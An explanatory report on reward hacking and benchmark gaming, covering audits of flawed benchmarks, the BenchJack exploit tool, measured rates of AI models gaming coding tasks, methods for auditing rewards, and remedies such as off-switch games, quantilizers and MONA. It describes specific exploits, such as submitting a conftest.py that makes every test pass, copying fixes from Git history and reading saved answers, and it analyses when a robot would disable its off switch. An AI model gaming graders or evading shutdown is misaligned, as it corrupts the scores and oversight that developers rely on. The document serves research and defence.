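In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported on an agent they had built to score as highly as possible on eight popular benchmarks without doing any of the tasks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent scored about 100% on six of them, 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer.

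The same team's tool, BenchJack, automates such audits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on ten benchmarks in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. It reached near-perfect scores on nine and found 219 separate flaws.

One of the exploits takes nine lines of code. SWE-bench runs its tests in the same workspace that holds the agent's files. The grader first restores the official test files, but it leaves new files in place. PyTest, the testing program, automatically loads a file called conftest.py, so an agent can submit one that changes every result to a pass.

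Other audits checked whether the tests and answer keys were correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 500 problems that engineers had already screened. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the corrections to a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

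| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% had flawed tests or descriptions |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks, with a closer look at 286 | 27.4% broken according to a review led by AI agents, 34.1% according to engineers |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 42% had errors (135 corrected, 12 removed) |

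OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is not a rate for the whole of SWE-bench Verified. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all 82 would score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Further gains would therefore have come increasingly from problems that a good engineer might well fail.

### Accepting wrong work and rejecting right work

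The Berkeley exploits worked because graders accepted incorrect work, whereas most of the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified make the tests reject correct work. The two kinds of fault are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues, for example, cite OpenAI's audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass the tests, which is not what OpenAI reported. A measure can also have both faults. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example of each: the coding benchmark SWE-Lancer let agents overwrite its tests, and a web benchmark marked correct actions wrong because its grader looked for a page element that no longer existed.

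A grader rewards gaming directly when it accepts wrong work, and indirectly when it rejects correct work, because honest work then earns less reward. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never gives. An engineer who solves the problem but picks another name fails, while a model that has memorised or copied the published fix passes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, its reasoning drew on the project's release notes for a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

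Overly strict tests can do as much harm in training as a loophole. Suppose a model works honestly in 90% of its attempts and copies a fix in the other 10%, and copied fixes always pass. If the tests accept 80% of the honest attempts, copying accounts for 12% of all passes. If they accept only 5%, copying accounts for 69%. The stricter tests would therefore mostly train the model to copy, even though every solution they accepted was correct.

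SWE-bench Pro has both kinds of fault. Some tests require details that the prompt never mentions, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best models still score 80.3%. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, at least 14.4 points of that score come from them. Engineers named weak tests as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, so at least 5 points come from tasks that are mainly too strict, too vague or misleading. Models may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the fix or copied it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories.

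Errors in an answer key don't always change which model comes first. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar after Epoch corrected FrontierMath. The rise suggests the benchmark had often denied models credit for right answers. The old version may still have been good enough for comparing models, but training a model on it would have rewarded some wrong answers.

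### Possible exploits and actual ones

An exploit that works in an audit doesn't show that any published score depended on it. BenchJack is designed to cheat, while an ordinary model may never try. Finding out whether models used the flaws requires reading the records of their runs.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked 3,810 runs that had passed their tests for gaming. Language models judged each run and confirmed gaming only if the record showed a specific trick, a deliberate choice to use it and a link to the grade. The table gives the share of passed tasks with at least one passing attempt that involved confirmed gaming.

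| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |

BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on both SWE-bench Pro and a version of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line. Yet the same models gamed one benchmark far more than the other, so how much of a benchmark an audit finds exploitable is a poor guide to how much gaming took place. The kind of loophole probably matters. Much of the gaming on SWE-bench Pro consisted of reading the published fix in the Git history, which is easier than tampering with a grader.

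Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the two newest models have better values. Access to project histories and the internet differed between the groups of runs, which could explain part of the drop. People checked only a small sample of the automated judges' verdicts. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31, and the judges gave the same verdict on all 31.

The objection is therefore right about any particular score, since a system may have earned it without exploiting the benchmark's flaws, however bad they are. The objection is weaker when a designer is about to train a new system, because that system may exploit flaws that its predecessors did not. Of the 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that both Claude Opus 4.7 and the later Fable 5 passed, 25 showed gaming by Fable 5 alone and one showed gaming by Opus 4.7 alone.

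### State the goal separately

An audit can begin with pen and paper. For example, a measure for a self-driving car in a simulator might give 1 point for each kilometre driven and subtract 50 for each crash. This is a simplified version of the rewards that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined from 19 published studies in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. They devised eight sanity checks for reward functions and found that most of the published rewards, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three.

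The auditor starts by writing down what the car is for, without mentioning points. Passengers should reach their destination safely, legally, in reasonable time and in some comfort. Fuel, wear and pollution matter too, as do the interests of pedestrians and other drivers. The measure omits nearly everything on this list, including whether passengers reach their destination.

An auditor can also use the written goal to find the parts of a measure that reward a method rather than a result. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 studies rewarded methods, such as staying near the centre of the lane or overtaking. A car has to leave the centre of its lane to avoid a cyclist, so a reward for staying there can work against the goal. Russell and Norvig's rule to design the measure around results addresses the same mistake.

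### Score an idle agent and known good work

An agent that does nothing should score zero. The parked car does, but real measures can fail this check in ways their designers don't expect.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that rated the quality of code from 1 to 5. A second model rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced all the grading criteria with a meaningless placeholder. The rating model then returned text with no ratings in it, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing number. Because 3 was near the average reference rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the rewrite. Testing a grader that always answers 3 would have exposed the problem in advance.

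The coding benchmark in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has a rule against a similar failure, in which an agent could try to pass by stopping the tests from running. A step scores zero if the program doesn't build, if fewer tests run than expected, or if grading takes too long.

Known good work should pass. To check this, the auditor can ask several engineers to solve the task from the description alone and run the tests on their solutions. A single reference solution is not enough, because the tests may have been written around it, as they were in the `get_annotation` problem. The auditor can then break each engineer's solution slightly, for instance by removing one required feature, and check that it fails.

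### Compare rankings with experts'

The next step is to collect pairs of behaviours where experts agree on which is better, and check whether the measure gives that one the higher score. For example, a car that drives 10 kilometres to its destination without incident scores 10, while one that drives 100 kilometres and crashes once scores 50. Nobody would prefer the second trip, so the measure fails the check.

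Checking more pairs makes it easier to find rare faults. If a measure disagrees with the experts on 5% of all pairs, 60 randomly chosen pairs have a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. But the pairs also need to include strange behaviour, such as a car that never leaves the slip road, because an optimiser may produce behaviour far from anything a normal driver does.

### Compute the trade-offs

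Every measure that adds up several quantities sets a rate of exchange between them. A car that drives $d$ kilometres and has $c$ crashes scores

$$d - 50c$$

On this measure, a parked car and a car that crashes once every 50 kilometres both score 0. Knox and colleagues call such a tie an indifference point. A car that crashes once every 60 kilometres therefore scores higher than a parked one.

The measure also lets speed make up for crashes, at the same rate of 50 kilometres per crash. In an eight-hour shift, a car that averages 30 kilometres an hour and never crashes scores 240. A car that averages 60 kilometres an hour and crashes once every 100 kilometres covers 480 kilometres and has 4.8 crashes on average, so it also scores 240. An agent maximising this measure would have no reason to prefer the safer car.

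The auditor compares the indifference point with the risk that people would accept. If people would accept one crash per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be a million points. A beginner that crashes often would then score best by staying parked, so the designer may be tempted to lower the penalty until the car starts to drive. Knox and colleagues treat such trial-and-error tuning as a warning sign. They advise putting any encouragement the learner needs in a separate reward, so that the main one still measures results.

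### Measure the distance to a trusted reward

Checking individual pairs and trade-offs leaves most of a reward function untested. Two mathematical methods instead compare one whole reward function with another, without training an agent on either.

Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced the first, EPIC, in 2020. Two rewards can look different and still favour the same behaviour. One might be ten times the other, or it might include carefully designed bonuses for progress that cancel out over a whole trip. EPIC adjusts both rewards to remove such bonuses and then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between them over a chosen sample of situations and actions. The distance is

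$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

The EPIC distance between two reward functions depends on the situations sampled. Suppose a proxy matches the true reward except for an unrelated error of about 10 standard deviations in one situation out of a million. The EPIC distance is only about 0.005, yet an agent that can stay in that situation will collect the false reward at every step. STARC, which Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a family of distances that also take into account how actions change the environment. A small STARC distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy. The limit includes a constant that depends on the environment, so the guarantee may be weak in practice.

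Both methods compare the proxy with a reference reward, so a designer cannot use them to check how far a new measure is from an unwritten goal. A designer who had the true reward could use it instead of a proxy. The methods are more useful when a trusted reward exists but is too slow or expensive for training, or when a designer wants to know how much a revision has changed an existing measure.

### Attack the measure

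The auditor then has a strong optimiser score as highly as possible on the measure by any means. For the driving measure, it would soon find that a car circling an empty car park earns a point per kilometre with almost no risk of crashing. Raising the crash penalty would only increase the advantage of circling over driving on roads.

BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and keeps score, then searches for known types of flaw, and finally writes and tests an exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions that a model would have during a normal run, because an attack that requires the auditor's privileges is not evidence of what a model could do. Wang and colleagues also provide a 30-question checklist for designers who want to look for the same flaws by hand.

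The attacker should be at least as capable as the system that will train on the measure, because weaker agents may not be able to carry out the exploits that matter. The auditor should also tell the attacker to cheat, because a model may rarely use exploits unprompted even when it can find them, as EleutherAI's experiments showed.

Someone then has to read the highest-scoring runs. If 10 runs in 10,000 earn a top score through an exploit, a random sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including one, whereas the 50 highest-scoring runs may include all 10.

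### Keep a check the optimiser never sees

A second check can reveal gaming that the main measure misses, as the gold reward did in the training experiments by Gao and colleagues. For the car, this check could be the share of passengers who arrive safely on unfamiliar routes. Some of the official tests in *Multi-step SWE* are public, so an agent could memorise the answers. The grader therefore also runs altered versions, such as tests for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network with different account balances. The agent can't read the expected results or write to the file that records its reward.

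Wahi reports that some agents passed 100% of their tests by reading saved answers from their workspace, although they could do only 68% of the work themselves. The system he now uses keeps some test cases out of the optimiser's reach and adds "canary" cases that agents can't pass legitimately, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. His report covers one developer's systems, with 9 to 100 cases in each set, so it can show that these failures happen but not how common they are.

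A hidden check loses its value if developers use it to choose between systems. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, chance typically shifts the score by about 5 points. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 9 points too high on average. Selecting versions this way also optimises the hidden check, even if the agents never see it.

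### Decide when to stop

The last step before training is to write down which results would stop it, because otherwise a rising score can look like a reason to continue. One possible rule is to stop if the training score has risen at two successive checkpoints while the hidden score has not. Another is to stop as soon as reviewers confirm a case of gaming among the highest-scoring runs, and to resume only after fixing the flaw.

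*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failure that a rule of this kind could catch. A model earned reward for meeting a list of written criteria, as judged by a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini. The reward rose sharply, but scores from a panel of reference graders improved much less. The model performed best after 200 training steps, and further training made it worse.

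The rule has to allow for chance. A fall of 3 points means little on a check with 100 tasks, but it deserves attention on one with 1,000 tasks, where chance shifts the score by only about 1.6 points. Benchmark designers often neglect this. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

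### What an audit can miss

A measure that passes an audit may still have flaws the auditor didn't find. If 300 attacks all fail, each attack probably has less than a 1% chance of success, but a million attempts at just under that rate could still produce thousands of successes. There may also be too many flaws to list, as the information bound of Marklund and colleagues suggests for very capable agents.

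An auditor may also fail to recognise a flaw, and this is more likely when the system being graded has more knowledge than its grader. Better graders reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. When the rubric study replaced GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the training reward stayed close to the panel's verdicts, but the panel still rejected 15% to 21% of the criteria that the stronger grader newly counted as met in medicine, and 19% to 28% in science. The stronger model also costs much more to run, which is one reason developers still use weak graders.

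Human experts have the same limitation. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, yet many of the errors remained until 2026. In May of that year, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, though people had not finished checking the flagged errors. More capable models can therefore improve audits as well as make them harder, but a model that helps to audit a grader may miss the same errors as the grader.

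Other flaws appear only once training is under way, because no one can list in advance every path that a system will learn to use. The Qwen team removed the obvious routes to published fixes, but its coding agent learned to restore them. Luo and colleagues mention a similar report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose agents looked for answers through unintended paths during production training.

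### Audit again after each repair

Fixing a known exploit often leaves another one open. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark and then ran BenchJack again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. In the benchmarks that were hard to repair, the agent and the grader often shared a workspace, and patching the code can't change that basic design.

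The four better-designed benchmarks went through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from near 100% to below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks. A stronger attacker might still find exploits in those two.

Luo and colleagues explain why replaying the old exploit isn't enough to test a repair. In one SWE-bench Pro task, a repair blocked the Git command that had revealed protected content, so the recorded exploit failed. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the workspace, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. The researchers found the leak only because they let agents try the repaired task again.

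Repeating a task after it has been repaired also shows whether honest work can still succeed. Three models had solved a robot-modelling task by downloading a published description of the robot. After Luo and colleagues cut off internet access, each model tried three more times, and only one of the nine attempts passed. The researchers judged that pass honest, so the task was hard but not impossible. Their evidence comes from only three repaired tasks.

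### Repair a reward from feedback

A designer who finds a flaw can rewrite the reward by hand, train again and look for the next flaw. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this cycle. Their method keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction $g_t$ from people's preferences:

$$\hat{r}_{t+1} = \hat{r}_{\text{proxy}} + g_t$$

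In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and shows people pairs of runs, one by that agent and one by a reference policy that is safe but need not be very good. It then uses their choices to update the correction.

Pan's traffic task can illustrate the idea. Stopping the car on the slip road scored 27.3 in the earlier example, and merging scored 25. A person who sees both runs prefers merging. The method assumes that the probability of preferring run 1 to run 2 is

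$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{r}(1) - \hat{r}(2))}}$$

so the flawed reward predicts only a 9% chance of this choice. Taking 3 points off the stopped car's run raises the prediction to 67%. Adding 3 points to the merging run would do the same, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the score of the worse run, because designers more often overrate bad behaviour than underrate good behaviour. The method also avoids changing the reward where people already agree with it. Both tendencies weaken over successive rounds, in case the assumptions behind them are wrong.

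On tests that included Pan's tasks, the method matched or beat the alternatives, such as learning a whole reward from scratch, and needed far fewer preferences. However, the preferences came from a mathematical model of human choice. Real people would have to notice what is wrong with a run, which is easy for a parked car but difficult for a subtle error in a large program. The method must also let an agent exploit the flawed reward before anyone can correct it, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real road.

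### Watch the training run

Some flaws appear only during training, so developers also need to monitor it. They can run the hidden check at regular intervals, read the highest-scoring runs and investigate any sudden jump in reward. A language model can screen far more records than people can. But if developers penalise whatever the screening model flags, training favours both good behaviour and misbehaviour that the screening model can't detect, so the flags may disappear while the system keeps exploiting the measure.

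Even a mediocre monitor can detect gaming quickly if it is common. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught about half of the gaming on complex coding tasks. If 10 of a day's 1,000 runs involve gaming and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it will miss all ten less than once in a thousand days. But its mistakes may not be independent, because a monitor that doesn't recognise a particular trick may miss it every time. People therefore also need to read some of the high-scoring runs that the monitor has passed.

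## Ways to depend less on the measure

Some flaws will remain even after a careful audit, so several researchers have looked for ways to make them matter less. Their proposals change how an agent uses its measure instead of trying to perfect the measure. Each proposal has to rely on something else, such as a person's judgement or a record of safe behaviour, and that can be flawed too.

### Making the agent unsure of its goal

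Stuart Russell's main objection to the standard model is that a machine with a fixed objective has no reason to accept correction. If the machine is certain that its score is all that matters, a person who tries to stop it is an obstacle. Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do.

An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, expresses this idea mathematically. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the human knows. An order, a complaint or a written reward function is therefore evidence about the goal, and the robot can keep learning while it works. Marklund and colleagues name this kind of continued learning as one possible way to reduce the risk of catastrophe without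 making the agent less capable.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this kind to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action and can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −8 points to the human, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot's three options are worth

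$$\text{act: } \tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-8) = 1 \qquad \text{switch off: } 0 \qquad \text{wait: } \tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 5$$

The robot gains 4 points by leaving the off switch alone, because the human will use it only if the action would do harm. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the same reasoning explains why free evidence is worth having. But the robot gains only if the human's decision depends on what the action is worth. If the switch were triggered at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would do better to disable it.

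Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10(1 - \varepsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 8\varepsilon = 5 - 9\varepsilon$$

This comes to 4.1 points if the human errs one time in ten and 3.2 if the human errs one time in five. Once the error rate exceeds 4/9, or about 44%, the robot does better to act without asking. A more confident robot reaches that point much sooner:

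| Robot's confidence that the action is worth 10 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.982 | 9.99 | 0.08% |

A robot that is 99% sure would therefore override a human who makes one mistake in a hundred decisions. Sometimes it should. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a robot that is 99% sure for bad reasons has the same incentive to ignore people.

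A robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use to them, so designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn the value from that source and then decide for itself.

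### When the robot's assumptions are wrong

These results also assume that the robot reasons from correct premises. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. In its example, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ points and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the robot considers both equally likely. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$.

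The faulty robot always prefers the risky action. It assumes that people choose the best option except for rare slips, and stopping is never best under its own reward function, so it treats an order to stop as a slip. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, it loses 50 points, which lowers the overall average by 2.5. All the other cases together can add at most 1.45, so the robot does more harm than good on average, whatever orders the human gives.

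Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble. So can a wrong understanding of what the human is doing. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one that looks similar. It watches a person choose the good one many times, concludes that it can predict the person perfectly, and then does the bad one every time.

If the robot has a hard-wired rule to stop on command, the human can give orders that score 0.9 points on average. But the faulty robot gets around this rule if it can avoid the places where the command works. Carey therefore argues for a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the program is wrong, and for a robot that has no incentive to remove or avoid that module. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't supply one.

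*Human Control* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that an agent in an assistance game would obey a request to shut down under certain conditions, including that the agent can work out the human's values from what it observes and that the human does not ask it to shut down unnecessarily. These conditions are restrictive, and such agents can often fail to follow shutdown instructions.

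An assistance game can protect people from a flaw in a written measure, as long as the robot's prior includes what they really want. Much of the designer's work then moves from writing the measure to describing how people's behaviour reveals their preferences, and a mistake in that description can be harder to see than a badly chosen reward.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

A designer who has already written a reward function can apply the same idea to it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot ask why the designer chose this reward for the environment the designer had in mind. Their rule is

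$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \;\propto\; e^{\beta V}$$

where $V$ is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and $\beta$ is how good the robot believes the designer to be at writing rewards. Two possible goals that call for the same behaviour in training are then equally good explanations of what the designer wrote.

The vacuum cleaner from the start of this report shows how this can help. Its designer rewarded dirt sucked up, with a cleaner in mind that couldn't dump any. In that setting, the designer might equally have wanted clean squares. A robot that can dump dirt should therefore consider both goals and look for a plan that is acceptable under either. The table compares each plan with prompt cleaning in the original setting, which scored 2 for dirt sucked up and 18 for clean squares.

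| Policy over ten steps | Change in dirt score | Change in clean-square score | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A, clean B, then do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on A, suck and dump in turn | +3 | −13 | −13 |
| Clean A, clean B, then dump and suck on B | +3 | −4 | −4 |

The cautious robot cleans both squares and stops. Without the comparison with training, it would compare only each plan's lower raw score (2, 5 and 5) and go back to dumping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points in their experiments, and behaviour in training worked best.

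Those experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The designer had planned for dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava. A robot that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them largely avoided lava, even when its sensors had no category for it. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three known types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

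Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids pleasant surprises, and would drive around an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest that the robot ask the designer about such cases. The method is also unlikely to work unless the robot's list of possible rewards includes something close to the true one. In the vacuum example, a robot whose list didn't include a reward for clean squares would still dump dirt.

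### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Another approach keeps the measure but limits how far the agent can go in pursuing it. For language models, the usual limit is a penalty for departing from their original behaviour, but this can fail to prevent the rare, hugely overrated answers that Kwa and colleagues described.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a stricter penalty, which Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe and build on. The agent maximises

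$$J(\pi, \hat{r}) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\mu_\pi$ records how often policy $\pi$ takes each action in each situation. For the trusted policy, that record is $\mu_0$. To calculate $\chi^2$, we square each difference in frequency, divide it by the trusted policy's frequency and add up the results, so behaviour that the trusted policy almost never shows becomes very expensive.

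In the earlier example, such an answer went from once in $10^{21}$ to once in a million, and the usual penalty barely registered it. The stricter one gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{(10^{-6})^2}{10^{-21}}} \approx 31{,}600$$

before multiplying by $\lambda$, so the 10 points gained no longer cover the penalty unless $\lambda$ is tiny.

These frequencies are hard to estimate. When Liu and colleagues tested the method, agents still spent time in situations that the trusted policy never reached, because the network that estimates the difference hadn't trained for long enough. In a traffic task, training the network for longer cut the time spent in those situations by about half. The penalty also discourages unfamiliar good behaviour, and it can't help if the trusted policy is unsafe.

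### Sampling from the top one per cent

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she proposed in 2016, puts a firm limit on how much more likely any action can become. It considers the actions that a trusted policy might take, ranks them by their expected score on the measure, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how often the trusted policy would take them. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so

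$$P(\text{harmful loophole}) \;\leq\; \frac{P_0(\text{harmful loophole})}{q}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability under the trusted policy. If that policy hits a harmful loophole once in a million choices, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% does so at most once in ten thousand. The bound holds however large the loophole's false score is, and the designer doesn't need to know what the loophole is.

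The designer gives up some performance in return. If the scores of ordinary actions follow a standard normal distribution, the trade-off looks like this:

| How the agent chooses | Highest possible chance of hitting the loophole | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.75 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 |
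| Random choice from the top 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 |
| Best of a million samples | 63% | 4.86 |

Sampling from the top 1% achieves a little over half of the gain from taking the best of a million.

A one-in-ten-thousand chance of hitting the loophole is still high for an agent that makes many choices. After 10,000 choices, the chance of having hit it at least once could be as high as 63%. The problem is worse when harm takes several steps, because an agent that quantilizes each step separately can make a three-step sequence a million times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. Ranking whole plans instead keeps the original bound, but the designer then needs a trusted source of whole plans.

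The trusted policy also has to be very safe. Several of the models described earlier gamed more than 1% of their tasks. If a quantilizer used such a model as its trusted policy, and gaming earned the highest scores, the entire top 1% could consist of gaming.

Picking the best of 100 answers is closely related to using a quantilizer. It makes each answer at most 100 times as likely, just as sampling from the top 1% does. In experiments, Gao and colleagues found that this kind of selection improved the true reward at first and then made it worse. The bound is useful against rare disasters, but less so against small errors that affect many answers.

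### Preparing for the worst plausible measure

A restricted agent still relies on one measure, whose errors may be systematic. Liu and colleagues instead train the agent against every reward that could plausibly be the true one. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy in situations that the trusted policy visits. They then train the agent to find the policy with the highest worst-case score across all rewards with that correlation.

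The opponent's best choice has an exact solution. With rewards measured in standard deviations from the trusted policy's average, the agent maximises

$$r\,\bar{r} - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \bar{r}^2}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is its average proxy reward and $\chi^2$ is the same measure of departure from trusted behaviour. Suppose $r$ is 0.4 and two policies both have an average proxy reward of 2. One gets there with a $\chi^2$ of 4.25 and is sure of at least 0.34 points more than the trusted policy. The other departs further, with a $\chi^2$ of 13, and could end up 1.95 points below it.

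Liu and colleagues compared this method with the stricter penalty on several tasks, including some from Pan's experiments. The trusted policy scores 0 throughout the table. The language model was trained on a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter one supplied the true reward.

| Task | True reward, penalty | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
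|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case training greatly improved the worst case on every task, though some improvement was likely because the training optimises the worst case. The true reward fell on the traffic and language tasks. Even the improved worst cases are below zero, so none of these agents is guaranteed to do better than the designer's existing policy.

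A second test is more persuasive because it uses many plausible rewards instead of only the worst one. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 such rewards at each of several levels of correlation. Across a wide range of these levels, worst-case training had the highest average reward and the least variation.

The method depends on the choice of $r$, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. If the designer sets it too high, the agent relies on the proxy too much, and if it is too low, the agent guards against implausible rewards. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

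They also tested a version in which the agent knows which features matter, such as speed and acceleration, but not how much each one matters. In traffic, the agent's worst case across rewards built from those features was 0.20. When the rewards could also use journey time, which was missing from the agent's list, as it was from the original flawed measure, the worst case fell to −0.12.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a simpler safeguard. The agent gives less weight to a reward when several estimates of an action's value disagree or when human raters disagree about the action. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds with simulated human raters. Singha assumes that disagreement is greatest where the reward is most wrong, but estimates learned from the same flawed reward can agree perfectly. In CoastRunners,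 for example, they could all have assigned a high value to steering the boat in circles to collect power-ups.

### Rewarding only steps an overseer can judge

In many exploits, the agent first takes a step that looks pointless or harmless but helps it get reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the early step credit for the later reward, so the agent learns the whole sequence even if nobody watching would have understood it.

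In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method called MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, that removes this credit. An overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be. The agent earns this approval along with any immediate reward for the step, but nothing for what happens afterwards. The overseer can think far ahead, but training doesn't reward the agent for setting up a later payoff that the overseer doesn't foresee.

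An agent might first write tests for a program and then write the program. Its program always passes careless tests but passes careful ones only 60% of the time. If training rewards only passing, it favours careless tests. Under MONA, an overseer reads the tests and rewards the agent for them, so training favours careful tests as long as the overseer can recognise them.

The DeepMind team tested a task of this kind with language models. Ordinary training led to tests that were easier to pass, while training with MONA did not. In a grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the run once it detected this. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more boxes for extra points. The agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box.

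These tasks were small, and the exploits were the kind MONA should prevent. A one-step exploit can still succeed, for example if a bad test looks good to the overseer. The overseer's approval is also a measure, so it can have biases like the one that filled ChatGPT's answers with goblins. MONA gives the agent fewer ways to exploit these biases because the overseer only has to judge one step at a time, but MONA also relies more on the overseer's judgement.

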